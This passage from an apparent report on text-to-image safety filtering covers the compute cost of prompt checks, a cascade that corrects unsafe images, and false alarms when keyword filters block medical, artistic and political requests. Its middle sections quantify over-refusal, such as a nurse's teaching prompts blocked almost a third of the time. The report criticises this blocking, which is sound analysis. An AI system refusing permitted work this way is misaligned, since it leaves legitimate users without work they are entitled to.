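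Large providers may be able to run a compute-heavy check on every prompt. Users create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to company figures reported in Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). With one prompt per image and 0.383 seconds per check, checking every prompt would occupy about 2,500 graphics cards continuously, while checking 5% would occupy about 130. But the faster version of Images 2.6 needs at least six seconds per image, so the check would add at most about 6% to the waiting time. The Images 2.5 card describes language-model checks before generation, but no earlier stage that uses less compute.

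A cascade can also save computation by correcting only unsafe pictures. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024) describes a method that adjusts the prompt's embedding and the starting noise until the picture is safe. The method runs only if the first picture is unsafe, so most users never wait for it. When it runs, it takes on average about as long as generating ten pictures. For the image generator FLUX, it also raises peak memory from about 35 to 68 gigabytes, and the operator has to keep that memory available even if few prompts need it.

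### Who gets the false alarms

An average error rate can hide a much higher one for a particular group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 99,000 harmless prompts in the example are about medicine, and that the filter blocks 30% of them because they mention body parts, drugs or injuries. Those 600 prompts account for nearly a third of the false alarms. The filter blocks only about 1.4% of the other harmless prompts, but it refuses a nurse who makes teaching materials almost a third of the time.

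Keyword filters also block legitimate requests from artists and people who write about politics. A list that contains "nude" blocks a poster for a life-drawing class, and one that contains "arrest" blocks an illustration for a news story about a protest. Covering more languages adds false alarms. For example, listing the German word "Gift", which means "poison", can block English requests that mention a gift. The operator can remove an entry after complaints, but only if users whose requests were blocked know why and bother to complain.

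No word list can fully solve this, because permitted and forbidden prompts often share the same words. *FlowGuard*'s exception for self-harm prevention requires a judge that can tell a recovery leaflet from encouragement of self-harm. *FlowGuard* tested such a judge using Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, at a setting that removes random variation from its answers, so a check on meaning can also be fairly repeatable. For ambiguous words, the operator can keep the list but have a match send the prompt to a language model instead of blocking it. The nurse would then wait about 0.4 seconds longer and, if the model judges correctly, get her picture.
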